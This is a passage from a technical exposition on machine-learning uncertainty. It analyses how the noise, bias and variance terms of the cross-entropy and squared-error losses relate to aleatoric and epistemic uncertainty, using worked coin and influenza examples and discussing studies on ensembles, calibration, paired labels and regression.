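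A single model that confidently disagrees with the rest can therefore dominate the variance. If nine models give label 1 a probability of 0.9 and a tenth gives it 0.000001, the mutual information is 0.19 nats and the variance is 1.04 nats. The higher figure is right as an account of the loss, since the tenth model loses 13.8 nats every time label 1 occurs. But the variance is less attractive for ranking inputs by how much is unknown about them, because one failed training run can determine the ranking.

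Both measures also depend on where in the probability range the models disagree. Two models that predict 0.3 and 0.7 have a variance of 0.087 nats and a mutual information of 0.082. Two that predict 0.59 and 0.99 are just as far apart, but their variance is 0.188 and their mutual information is 0.148. Wimmer and colleagues (2023) criticize mutual information for this, on the principle that shifting a set of predictions without changing its spread should not change epistemic uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues reply that the principle concerns the choice of loss. The squared error penalizes equal gaps in probability equally, but the cross-entropy penalizes them more near 0 and 1. The reply seems right to the extent that uncertainty should be measured by the loss it causes, but it will not persuade someone who wants a measure that is independent of any loss.

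Other researchers have proposed the remaining combinations of centre and direction. Alamri and colleagues show that E[KL(q || c)] is the mutual information plus KL(q̄ || c), and that E[KL(q̄ || q)] is the variance plus the same term. This term is 0.006 nats in the worked example, but it becomes infinite if one model assigns zero probability to a label and another does not. The variance term may also appear in this literature as "reverse modified Bregman information."

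### What averaging models removes

The most direct way to reduce the variance is to average the logits of several independently trained models. As the number of models grows, the variance falls towards zero while the bias stays the same, so the expected loss falls towards noise plus bias.

This is strong evidence that the variance is reducible, but weaker evidence that it reflects a lack of knowledge, because retraining with new seeds adds no information about the labels. Gruber and Buettner show that averaging over seeds with a fixed training set removes only the part of the variance that the seeds caused. The rest comes from the draw of the training set, and removing it takes further training sets, and therefore more data. Only this second part fits the ordinary meaning of ignorance, since the first can be removed with more computation alone.

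In practice, people usually average probabilities, which also shifts the bias. The next table extends the earlier comparison from two runs to a very large number of runs, for two values of p.

| Prediction | Expected loss if p = 0.7 | Expected loss if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen model | 0.729 | 0.509 |
| Average of many models' logits (0.75) | 0.617 | 0.398 |
| Average of many models' probabilities (0.70) | 0.611 | 0.441 |

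Averaging the models' probabilities and averaging their logits both beat the single model, but which is better depends on the true label probabilities. With two labels, if the models agree on which label is likelier, averaging probabilities gives a less confident prediction than averaging logits. This helps if the models are overconfident but hurts if they are underconfident.

Gupta and colleagues estimated the bias and variance for ensembles of real networks. They used WRN-28-10, a standard image classifier with 28 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The members of each ensemble differed only in their random seed, and they drew 20 ensembles of each size for the estimates.

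As the ensembles grew, averaging logits left the bias essentially constant, as the theory requires, while averaging probabilities lowered it on both data sets. The variance fell by similar amounts under the two methods, so averaging probabilities gave the lower loss, though most of its improvement still came from the fall in variance. The estimated bias was larger than the variance in both experiments, but all the networks shared one training set, which makes the bias look too large and the variance too small.

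The improvement from an ordinary deep ensemble therefore does not measure the variance term, because averaging probabilities also changes the bias. The theory does not guarantee that this change is favourable. Averaging logits instead isolates the variance, though the resulting classifier may be slightly worse.

A second set of experiments is harder to reconcile with the epistemic reading. Gupta and colleagues built ensembles for CIFAR-100 whose members also varied in depth, with 28, 40 or 52 layers chosen at random. These had much lower bias and somewhat higher variance than ensembles of a fixed depth. They also achieved a lower loss than ensembles fixed at 40 layers, which had roughly the same number of parameters. Ensembles of random width also had lower bias and higher variance, but their loss was no better than that of fixed-width ensembles of similar size. If variance simply measured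 epistemic uncertainty, the random-depth ensembles would have had more of it than the fixed-depth ones, even though they predicted better.

### A property of the procedure or of the model

The depth experiment illustrates a more basic objection. The variance describes how a training procedure's predictions vary across datasets and seeds, but the user of a model wants to know how much that model, trained on its particular data, still has to learn.

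The variance term can differ greatly from the epistemic uncertainty of the model actually trained. Suppose that a hospital's training set usually contains about five patients with some rare symptom, but this one happens to contain 200. By the 1/(2n) rule, a frequency estimated from 200 patients has a variance of about 0.0025 nats, and one estimated from five has roughly forty times as much. Retraining on fresh samples would mostly produce models trained on about five such patients, so the measured variance would be high even though the original model was trained on 200.

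*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Freddie Bickford Smith and co-authors, provides a framework for this objection, although it does not address retraining as such. It treats uncertainty as a property of the prediction a model makes after learning from the data it actually has. For the cross-entropy, this uncertainty is the entropy of that prediction, and the reducible part is how much the entropy would fall, on average, if new data arrived. That amount depends on the method of data collection, so the definition includes a rule for choosing new data. The paper classes expected loss, including loss averaged over training sets, as a measure of performance, and argues for keeping performance and uncertainty separate.

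Experiments by Gruber and Buettner support the premise that variance depends on the procedure. They repeatedly trained eight kinds of classifier on simulated tasks. With support vector machines and Gaussian processes, the variance was high only in an area close to the training data. Decision trees had a narrow band of high variance along the boundary between classes, even where there were no data. For neural networks, the variance along the boundary increased with distance from the data. The data came from the same source each time, so these differences come from the methods.

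One reply is that a model's own entropy is a poor guide to what it has learned. For example, a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior and sees a fair coin land heads once predicts heads with probability 2/3, which has an entropy of 0.637 nats. With more tosses, the prediction approaches 1/2 and the entropy rises to 0.693 nats, so by this measure learning has increased the uncertainty by 0.057 nats. But the expected loss has fallen from 0.752 to 0.693 nats, because the prediction has improved. The excess loss, which includes the variance, reflects this improvement.

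Bickford Smith and co-authors recognise that new data can increase entropy, so they define the reducible part as an average. They also argue that uncertainty computed from a model alone cannot show whether to trust it without a comparison with something outside the model. The variance term allows such a comparison because it is part of a loss that we can test on labelled data.

The same difficulty applies to mutual information. The paper proves that, if the model is suitable and updates exactly, mutual information is the Bayesian's best estimate of the eventual fall in entropy. But the estimate can be poor. In the one-toss example it is 0.137 nats, although the entropy will rise. To test this more generally, Bickford Smith and co-authors simulated a fair coin and a normal distribution with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, repeating each case 50 times. The models were of the right type and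 the calculations were exact, yet the estimates were rough when there were few observations, because a model updated on few observations cannot simulate future data accurately.

A poor estimate can still be useful in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. The paper reports that choosing by mutual information works better than choosing by entropy, even in settings where entropy was the better guide to long-run learning. The suggested explanation is that mutual information more closely follows the short-run gain from the next few labels, which is what matters when choosing them.

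The objection limits this reading but doesn't refute it. The variance measures how much ignorance a training procedure leaves at an input, averaged over training sets of the same kind. When the actual training set is typical, that average can be close to the Bayesian answer. For example, after seven heads in ten tosses and with a uniform prior, the mutual information between the next toss and the coin's probability of heads is 0.040 nats. If that probability is really 0.7, retraining the same prediction rule on fresh batches of ten tosses gives a variance of 0.037 nats. When the training set is unusual at the input, as in the hospital example, the variance can seriously misstate the model's epistemic uncertainty there.

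### One model or many

Alamri and colleagues argue that the same disagreement can count as epistemic uncertainty or as part of the ordinary entropy, depending on what someone intends to deploy.

If a company will deploy one of the two models that predict 0.9 and 0.5, chosen at random, it is uncertain which prediction it will get. The total uncertainty of 0.611 nats then consists of 0.102 nats of mutual information, which Alamri and colleagues count as epistemic, and an average entropy of 0.509 nats. If the company instead deploys the average of the two, it has a single model that predicts 0.7, with an entropy of 0.611 nats. The two models' predictions are the same as before, but the company is no longer uncertain about which model it will get, so the 0.102 nats are now part of the entropy, which researchers conventionally read as aleatoric.

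Disagreement among ensemble members can even be desirable. When Alamri and colleagues average over training sets and analyze the individual members, this disagreement appears with a minus sign, as diversity that offsets the members' individual variance. They conclude that whether a formula measures epistemic uncertainty depends on which object makes the prediction and which sources of randomness the analysis keeps.

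Part of this problem is specific to the reversed loss, which depends on the models only through q̄. Deploying the average can therefore change only how the total is divided. The ordinary cross-entropy does fall. If p = 0.7, it drops from 0.729 nats for a randomly chosen model to 0.611 for the average, which has no bias here because it happens to equal p. The noise term, H(p), is the same in both cases, so disagreement among the models can't become part of it. Disagreement can only distort an estimate of the noise, for instance when someone uses the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction in place of the unknown H(p).

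The other part of the problem remains, because variance depends on which predictor is measured. A team that trains five networks, measures their disagreement and then deploys their average has measured the variance of a single network instead of the variance of the average. In the worked example, one model has a variance of 0.112 nats, and averaging the logits of five independent runs reduces this to about 0.02. If the five networks share a training set, the reduction is smaller, because averaging doesn't remove the variance that comes from the choice of training set.

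## Reading the noise term as aleatoric uncertainty

The noise term, H(p), matches aleatoric uncertainty almost by definition. It is a property of the data, so retraining or switching to a larger network doesn't change it. Gruber and colleagues likewise define aleatoric uncertainty by the true distribution of the label given the input, and count all remaining uncertainty as epistemic. This reading is hard to apply in practice because we can't observe p, and the usual substitutes for it can be far off.

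The noise is irreducible only for a fixed set of features. In the influenza example, it is 0.611 nats without a laboratory test. Suppose the test comes back positive for three quarters of the patients, and 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives have influenza. The overall share with influenza is still 70%, but the noise falls to 0.325 nats for every patient. The difference of 0.286 nats is aleatoric for a model that sees only the symptoms, but a doctor can remove it by ordering the test. A new feature can never increase the noise averaged over patients, because entropy is concave, but it can increase the noise for an individual patient if the result moves the probability of influenza closer to 50%.

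### Why single labels cannot reveal the noise

Random labels and a complicated deterministic rule can produce identical data. Suppose every label in one world is a fresh flip of a fair coin, so the noise is 0.693 nats everywhere. In another world, someone flipped a fair coin once for every possible input and recorded the results, and each input always gets its recorded label, so the noise is zero. If no input occurs twice, nobody can tell which world a data set came from, however large it is. A second label for the same input would help, because it always matches the first in the world with recorded labels but only half the time in the world with fresh flips.

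In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) proves a theorem about this problem. The paper considers methods that take n labelled examples and return, for a new input, an interval meant to contain the probability of label 1. The interval has to contain it with, say, 90% probability for every possible data distribution, although only on average over new inputs. Barber proves that when inputs have zero probability of repeating exactly, the interval must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. Roughly speaking, the method can't rule out the world with the list, where the probability of label 1 equals the label.

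The intervals are therefore very wide. If the true probability is 0.5 for every input, Barber's bound gives an average length of at least 0.9, and if it is 0.7, at least 0.83. The interval from 0 to 1, which requires no data, has length 1, so the data have hardly helped. The bound does not depend on the sample size, so more data of the same kind would not lower it.

Assumptions can make the estimate possible. If similar inputs have similar label probabilities, the labels of an input's neighbours can roughly substitute for repeated labels. Assuming a parametric model, such as one whose logits are linear in the features, also makes inference possible. But the intervals are invalid if the assumption is false, and Barber shows that no method can keep the guarantee for all distributions and still give short intervals whenever the true label probabilities are smooth.

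Exact repeats help too, if there are enough of them. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds that, with n examples, the interval can shrink towards zero when the number of distinct inputs is well below n², but not when it is far above n². The threshold is n² because each repeat is a matching pair, and the number of pairs grows with n². Ten thousand examples form about 50 million pairs, so matches are common if there are a million possible inputs and rare if there are a trillion. Photographs and sentences usually have so many possible values that matches are rare.

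Single labels set an upper limit on the average noise. The excess loss is never negative, so if a model has an expected test loss of 0.2 nats, the noise averages at most 0.2 nats. There is no matching lower limit without assumptions, because a better model might always exist. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) make the same point about training in *Experts Don't Cheat*: a falling cross-entropy shows that a model is improving, but without the entropy of p it is hard to know how much more it can improve.

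### The plug-in noise estimate

In practice, people usually estimate the noise from the models' predictions. According to Gruber's dissertation on proper scores, the ordinary purpose of a probabilistic classifier is to learn to express aleatoric uncertainty through its class probabilities. With several models, the plug-in noise estimate is the average entropy of their predictions.

In the earlier example with predictions of 0.9 and 0.5, the average entropy is 0.509 nats, while the true noise is 0.611 nats. The mean prediction equals the true probability, 0.7, but the estimate is still too low because entropy is concave, which makes the average of the entropies smaller than the entropy of the average prediction. The shortfall of 0.102 nats is the ensemble mutual information, as it is whenever the mean prediction equals p.

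The same thing happens when the model is the fraction of heads in n = 10 tosses of a coin with p = 0.7. The average entropy of that fraction is 0.556 nats, about 1/(2n) below the true entropy, and the variance term is also about 1/(2n). Scatter among the models therefore raises the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty and lowers the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, although the randomness of the labels hasn't changed.

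The entropy of the averaged prediction would give the correct 0.611 nats here, but it counts all disagreement between the models as noise. If the label is certain and two models predict 0.01 and 0.99, this entropy is 0.693 nats and the plug-in estimate is 0.056 nats, although the true noise is zero. If both models predict 0.6 for a certain label, both formulas give 0.673 nats, because a systematic error shared by the models inflates them equally. No formula based on the predictions alone can be right in all these cases, since the same predictions are compatible with any p.

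### What calibration does and does not guarantee

One way to try to fix the plug-in estimate is to calibrate the models. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, among the inputs for which it gives a label a probability of 0.7, that label should occur 70% of the time. One label per input is enough to check this, because calibration concerns only frequencies within groups of inputs. As Gruber notes, modern neural networks are often overconfident. This makes their entropies too low.

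A calibrated model can still be far from p. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heads with probability 0.5. The coin may be fair, or the model may be unable to distinguish coins with opposite biases, and the prediction is calibrated in both cases. Researchers call the extra error in the second case the grouping loss, because the model has put different inputs into one group. This loss is difficult to bound from above.

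If a model is calibrated, the plug-in estimate, which is the average entropy of its predictions, equals its average loss. Among inputs that receive the same prediction q, the labels follow q, so the average loss is −Σ q(y) ln q(y), which is H(q). This loss includes the excess loss as well as the noise. For example, if half of the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, a calibrated model that can't tell them apart predicts 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The true noise is 0.325 nats, and the other 0.368 nats are excess loss that a better model could remove.

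A stricter condition for ensembles has the same problem. *Can we trust our models?*, by Arthur Hoarau, proposes "epistemic calibration", which groups inputs by the whole distribution of the models' predictions, not just its mean, and requires the frequency of the label in each group to match the mean prediction. The variance of the predictions then equals their average squared distance from that frequency. For example, if the predictions are 0.9 and 0.5 and the frequency is 0.7, both are 0.04.

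Single labels are also enough to test this condition, and an ensemble that passes the ordinary check can still fail this one. But our group passes both when every input in it has p = 0.7, so the noise is 0.611 nats, and when 70% of the inputs are certain to have label 1 and the rest label 0, so there is no noise. Hoarau says explicitly that "truth" here means the average over inputs with the same prediction, not the probability at each input.

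### What a second label adds

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-ray scans to show how a second label per input can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In the example, a model gives each scan in a group a 50% probability that the broken bone needs a cast. Either all the scans are ambiguous, or half clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, and the model can't tell which. With one label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on half of the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

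If a label has probability p, two independent labels for the same input disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is twice the label's variance, which is the noise term of the squared-error decomposition, so the disagreement rate measures that noise without a model. But it doesn't fully determine the noise term for the cross-entropy, which is the label's average entropy. Suppose that in one group half of the inputs have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.9. In another, 36% have p = 0.5 and the rest are split evenly between p = 0 and p = 1. Pairs of labels have the same distribution in both groups and disagree 18% of the time, but the average entropy is 0.325 nats in the first group and 0.250 in the second.

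More labels per input can separate such cases. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels per input are enough for a noise measure proportional to p(1 − p), but for the entropy their guarantee requires more labels as the permitted error shrinks.

A few data sets have enough labels to estimate p directly. CIFAR-10H contains the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with at least 50 human annotations each. The average entropy of these annotations is 0.17, so people agree on most images. The entropy of 50 annotations is a plug-in estimate and comes out slightly too low, by roughly 0.01 nats for an image with two plausible labels. The entropy also depends as much on the annotators as on the image. Ahdritz and colleagues mention a photograph of a cat held by a person, which doesn't look ambiguous but divided the annotators.

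Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, used annotator entropy to test uncertainty estimates from 18 methods on ImageNet. For almost all the methods, the estimates had a rank correlation with annotator entropy of between 0.37 and 0.46, even with the best-performing way of turning each method's output into a single number. A correlation of 1 was impossible because many images have tied entropies, but the estimates still recovered only part of the ordering.

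### Training on pairs of labels

Collecting fifty annotations per image is expensive, but a model can learn from pairs. Johnson and colleagues train a network to predict two independent labels for the same input, and give it the first label before it predicts the second. The first label should change the second prediction only if the network hasn't learned p, much as copying helps only a student who is unsure of the answer.

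Let q(y) be the model's probability for label y, and q(y | y) its probability for the second label after seeing that the first was y. The measure of ignorance is

V(y) = q(y) [q(y | y) − q(y)].

For the coins that land heads 90% or 10% of the time, q is 0.5. After one head, the coin is probably biased towards heads, and the probability of a second head rises by 0.32 to 0.82. So V = 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which is the variance of the true probabilities around 0.5. For a coin known to be fair, the first toss doesn't change the probability of heads on the second, so V is zero. Subtracting V from q(1 − q) leaves the average label variance, which for the biased coins is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, or 0.9 × 0.1.

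Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated on pairs, V equals the average squared distance between its prediction and the true probability. At least 95% of predictions are then within √(V/0.05) of the truth, or within 0.14 if V is 0.001. For two labels, they also use a separate set of label pairs to derive an interval that holds when the model is not calibrated. This works because, for any prediction q, the product (Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q) has mean (p − q)². With one label, (Y − q)² has mean (p − q)² + p(1 − p), so the error can't be separated from the noise. Barber's theorem doesn't apply to paired labels, but this guarantee also holds only on average over inputs, not for each one.

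They tested the method on CIFAR-10H and on a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the centre of each image. The table compares each method's prediction of the squared error in its own probabilities with the actual squared error against the annotators' frequencies, summed over classes and averaged over eight training seeds. SNGP is a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer.

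| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but the disagreement among its members did not change. The outputs of both pair-trained networks reflected most or all of the increase in error.

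### Higher-order calibration and its successors

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to any number of labels. Their predictor outputs a mixture, which is a weighted set of possible label distributions. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same mixture, the true label distributions occur in proportion to the weights. The weighted average of the entropies of the distributions in the mixture then equals the average true noise over these inputs.

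This average entropy is the plug-in formula, so the theorem gives a condition under which the formula is correct. For predictions of 0.9 and 0.5, the formula gives noise of 0.509 nats, which would be correct if half of the inputs in the group had p = 0.9 and half had p = 0.5. In our example, they all have p = 0.7. The two predictions came from two training runs, and ordinary training does not make the variation between runs match the variation in true probabilities between inputs.

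To meet the condition approximately, Ahdritz and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and sorted images into 100 bins by predicted class and confidence. They used half of CIFAR-10H to record the mixture of annotator responses in each bin. On the other half, the error of the noise estimate fell as they used more labels per image, with a clear improvement beyond two labels. The guarantee covers the average noise in a bin, so the estimate can't identify one ambiguous image among many clear ones.

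Later work has mostly used pairs of labels too. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends the method to regression and confirms that a pair-predicting model trained on single labels can estimate only the total uncertainty. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) study how many pairs it takes to check a predictor that outputs a mean and an epistemic variance for binary classification. They add a little noise to both outputs and fit two regressions on the noisy values, one for the first label and one for the product of the two labels, which averages p². The error of the check shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n pairs, and they prove that no method can do better except by logarithmic factors. The same regressions can correct the predictor, but the guarantee applies only to the version with the added noise.

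All these methods need independent labels from the same p, which are not always available. A second doctor can give another opinion on a scan, but Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a health outcome happens only once per patient.

### A case where the noise is zero

One can also check a noise estimate on a problem where the true noise is known. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) studied neural networks that predict a molecule's energy from the types and positions of its atoms. The labels come from deterministic quantum-chemistry calculations, so the same arrangement of atoms always gets the same energy. The squared error therefore has no noise term, and all of it is reducible in principle.

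Each network predicts an energy and a variance, and training pushes the variance towards the network's squared error. Following the usual convention, Tolloso and colleagues call the average predicted variance of ten networks "aleatoric" and the variance among their predicted energies "epistemic". The ten networks differ only in their random seed. One group trained on 5,000 accurate energies that take a lot of computation to produce. Another first trained on 50,000 energies that take less computation, then fine-tuned on the accurate set. The researchers repeated everything on five splits of the data, and tested the networks on familiar molecules, new molecules and arrangements with higher energies than any in training.

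Tracking the two quantities through training tested whether they behaved as irreducible and reducible uncertainty. During fine-tuning, the "aleatoric" variance shrank along with the errors on the training data. On new molecules and higher energies, it fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the actual squared error, or less. After 100 passes through the accurate data, the squared error exceeded the predicted variance by an average of about 80 times that variance on new molecules and 200 times on higher energies. The variance also became much too small on new arrangements of familiar molecules, so unfamiliar test data can't be the whole explanation.

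These figures are for networks near the end of fine-tuning. When fine-tuning stopped at the best validation loss, after one to three passes, the mismatch was much milder, with an excess of about 7 times the predicted variance on higher energies. But the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" were misleading throughout. At the end of fine-tuning, the supposedly irreducible aleatoric part made up about two thirds of the total uncertainty on higher energies and four fifths on new molecules, when it should have been zero.

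Tolloso and colleagues suggest that the variance output is fitted to the size of the remaining training errors, whatever their cause, and predicts errors of that size on new inputs where the errors have not shrunk. They did not test this by changing how the variance is trained. A classifier can go wrong in a similar way. If it is flexible enough to give every observed training label a probability near one, its entropy on those inputs approaches zero, even where two labels were equally likely.

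A final experiment tested reducibility more directly. The researchers set aside 2,500 high-energy arrangements, added the labels of 500 of them to the training data and continued training. If the "aleatoric" variance measured label noise, it would be a poor guide to which arrangements to label. Gruber and colleagues cite an active-learning study in which examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. Here, choosing the 500 arrangements with the largest "aleatoric" variance reduced the error on other high-energy arrangements more than choosing at random did. For the networks with less computationally demanding pretraining, choosing by "aleatoric" variance worked as well as choosing by "epistemic" variance.

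## What the bias term does to both readings

Treating the noise as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance as epistemic uncertainty leaves out the bias. The bias can't be aleatoric, because it is zero when the central prediction equals p. If epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data or a better model could remove, it includes both the bias and the variance, which together make up the whole excess loss.

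*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) measures a model's epistemic uncertainty at an input by the model's excess loss there. The average of this excess loss over training runs is bias plus variance.

Ignoring the bias is sometimes harmless. In the example with predictions of 0.9 and 0.5, the variance makes up 0.112 of the 0.118 nats of excess loss. But the decomposition doesn't guarantee that the bias is small.

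### A shared error that looks like certainty

Suppose that p = 0.7 and every retrained model predicts 0.9. The variance is zero because the models agree, and the bias is KL(p || c) = 0.154 nats. The plug-in noise estimate is the entropy of a 0.9 prediction, 0.325 nats, although the true noise is 0.611 nats. Adding the variance to this estimate gives a total uncertainty of 0.325 nats, but the models' average loss is 0.765 nats per example. Training more models would not help, since they would all predict 0.9 too. Lahlou and colleagues warn of the same failure in deep ensembles.

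The next table adds two cases in which the models are underconfident. The variance is zero in every row.

| True probability | Every model predicts | Noise | Bias | Expected loss | Plug-in noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.325 | 0.116 | 0.441 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

When every model predicts 0.5, the plug-in estimate equals noise plus bias, so the whole bias passes for randomness in the labels. When every model predicts 0.7, the estimate is higher still than noise plus bias. In general, for two labels and no variance,

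expected loss − plug-in estimate = (q − p) ln [q / (1 − q)].

The right side is positive if the models are overconfident and negative if they are underconfident. Bias can therefore make the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty too high or too low, while the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stays at zero.

### Approximation error and estimation bias

Bias has two sources with different remedies. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, separate them by comparing three predictors: the true probabilities, the best model in the class that the training procedure searches, and the central prediction. Averaged over inputs,

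bias = approximation error + estimation bias.

The approximation error is the excess loss of the best model in the class. It is positive when the class does not contain the truth, for example when someone fits a straight line to a curve. The estimation bias is the loss of the central prediction minus the loss of that best model. It arises when training on finite data systematically misses the best model.

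The coin rules from the background section have no approximation error, because they can output any probability strictly between 0 and 1. But adding imaginary tosses still pulls the prediction towards one half. The table shows this effect for ten real tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, for which the true noise is 0.325 nats.

| Imaginary tosses added | Central prediction | Bias | Variance | Plug-in noise estimate |
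|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head and one tail | 0.848 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.429 |
| Ten heads and ten tails | 0.634 | 0.186 | 0.002 | 0.655 |

With more imaginary tosses, the variance falls to about a tenth, which on the usual reading means less epistemic uncertainty. But the excess loss rises from 0.034 to 0.188 nats. The bias in both rows is entirely estimation bias, which more data would remove. With 100 real tosses and one imaginary toss of each kind, the bias is about 0.0001 nats.

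Large neural networks are in much the same position as these rules. Brown and Ali note that very deep models can probably fit any function, which would make their approximation error zero and leave estimation bias and variance as the only sources of excess loss. Jiménez and colleagues argue that estimation bias therefore deserves more attention in deep learning. A network with more parameters than training examples needs some form of regularisation, such as stopping training early, penalising large weights or randomly switching off units during training. Regularisation usually raises the bias and lowers the variance, so the measured disagreement shrinks even though no new information has been added.

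Estimation bias can also be negative. Brown and Ali illustrate this with regression stumps, which are decision trees that split the data once and predict one constant on each side. The average of two stumps with different split points has three levels, so it can fit a curve better than any single stump. In an experiment with deeper trees, a negative estimation bias cancelled the positive approximation error beyond a depth of six, so the bias fell to zero. A bias of zero therefore doesn't prove that the model class contains the truth. Estimation bias can't be negative for logistic regression, because averaging logits that are linear in the features gives linear logits again. The central prediction is then itself a logistic regression and can't have a lower loss than the best one.

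In *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures*, Wolf, Balaji and colleagues (2024) group the bias with the noise instead. They call the sum "residual uncertainty" and describe it as irreducible for a fixed network architecture. That description is reasonable for approximation error, which only a different model class can remove, but not for estimation bias, which shrinks with more data even if the architecture stays the same.

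Gruber and colleagues dispute the common view that flexible networks make model uncertainty negligible, arguing that it assumes the data contain every relevant feature, measured without error. In the influenza example, 0.7 is the correct prediction for a model that sees only the symptoms, so there is no bias. If p also takes the laboratory test into account, the correct probabilities are 0.9 for patients who test positive and 0.1 for those who test negative, and the same prediction has a bias of 0.116 nats for the positives and 0.794 for the negatives. The average over all patients is 0.286 nats, exactly the amount by which the test reduced the noise. A missing feature counts as noise or as bias depending on which features define p, and a larger network can't recover it in either case.

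### How bias becomes apparent noise in regression

Jiménez and colleagues ran their experiments on regression, where the model predicts a number instead of label probabilities. As in the molecular study, each network outputs a mean f and a variance s. The usual aleatoric estimate is s, and the usual epistemic estimate is the variance of f across an ensemble.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derive what s converges to. Training minimises the average over examples of

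(y − f)² / (2s) + ½ ln s.

For a fixed f and a single value of s, setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = average of (y − f)². Write the label as y = m + ε, where m is the true mean and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is independent of f, the cross term averages to zero and

E[s] = E[(m − f)²] + σ².

The learned variance therefore exceeds the noise by the squared error of the predicted mean. Jiménez and colleagues cite this result, but the formula in their main text has the noisy label y where m should be. That counts the noise twice, because (y − f)² already contains σ², so the formula would give a learned variance of 2σ² even if the mean were predicted perfectly. Their appendix has the correct form.

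The independence assumption fails when a network has partly memorised the labels it uses to fit s. That may be why the learned variances in the molecular study fell so far below the squared error.

For their main experiment, Jiménez and colleagues generated data from

y = sin(1 / [5(x + 0.16)³]) + ε, with σ²(x) = x⁴,

for x between 0 and 1. Below x = 0.4 the function completes more than seven oscillations and there is almost no noise. Above 0.4 it declines smoothly but the noise is large. A good method should report high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty on the left, and the opposite on the right. The inputs follow a distribution that favours the right, so only about 18% of them fall below 0.4. A training set of 100 examples has fewer than three points there per oscillation.

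The experiment used a deep ensemble of networks with four hidden layers of 100 units each. On the left, the ensemble failed to recover the oscillations, which the paper attributes to regularisation. Its aleatoric estimate there was far too high, and its epistemic estimate was too low. The formula explains the high aleatoric estimate. A network that smooths the oscillations into a flat line has an average squared error of about 0.5, so its learned variance would be about the same, while the true noise variance at x = 0.2 is 0.0016.

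More data corrected this only in part. As the training set grew from 50 to 100 to 500 examples, the aleatoric estimate improved on the right but stayed too high on the left, while the epistemic estimate kept falling. The researchers suggest that the observations lie roughly symmetrically around the wrong mean, so the training procedure treats them as noise. The comparison varies the amount of data but not the strength of regularisation, so it doesn't show how much of the bias comes from limited data and how much from regularisation.

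The bias was measured by retraining on fresh samples from the known process. The table gives the deep ensemble's averages over the test set.

| Training examples | Deviation of predictions from the true mean | Epistemic estimate (a variance) | Distance of the aleatoric estimate from the true noise (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.235 |
| 500 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.122 |

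The deviation and the epistemic estimate are in different units, so comparing them requires squaring the deviation. The squared deviation is at least 0.022 with 100 examples and 0.010 with 500, still more than twice the epistemic estimate in each case. The paper reports that bias was largely uncorrelated with the epistemic estimates across the eight methods it studied. Two approximations to a Bayesian posterior, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation, gave much higher epistemic estimates than the others, which the researchers attribute to the methods' difficulty in learning the function.

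The effect was weaker on real data. Jiménez and colleagues also predicted the durations of New York taxi rides, after training on 1% of about 1.2 million examples. They used the learned variance of five networks trained on the full set as a stand-in for the true noise. The deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate was further from this reference where the estimated bias was high, as expected. But its average over all test rides was 0.122, within 0.0004 of the reference. The reference is also a learned variance, so it includes any squared error that remained after training on the full set.

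Zhang and colleagues propose a partial correction that estimates the noise in each label and subtracts it during training, with the estimates constrained to average zero. In the simplest case, with equal noise everywhere, the excess over σ² falls from the mean squared error of f to the variance of f's error across inputs. The correction thus removes a constant offset. It would do little for a network that flattens the oscillations, because that network's predictions are too high about as often as they are too low.

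As in regression, a measure of disagreement between classifiers misses the error they share. The other half of the regression result does not carry over, because a classifier has no separate output for the noise. Its probabilities are both its prediction and its estimate of the noise, so bias can also make that estimate too small. This happens, for example, when every model predicts 0.9 and the true probability p is 0.7.

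### Checking for bias on held-out data

Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. The exact variance term is a lower bound, but an overestimate of it may not be.

The error in the main example is easy to detect with held-out data. Among 100 new inputs for which the models predict 0.9, about 70 will have label 1. The standard error of that frequency is about 0.046, so the prediction is more than four standard errors from the observed frequency. Replacing 0.9 with the observed frequency would remove nearly all the bias.

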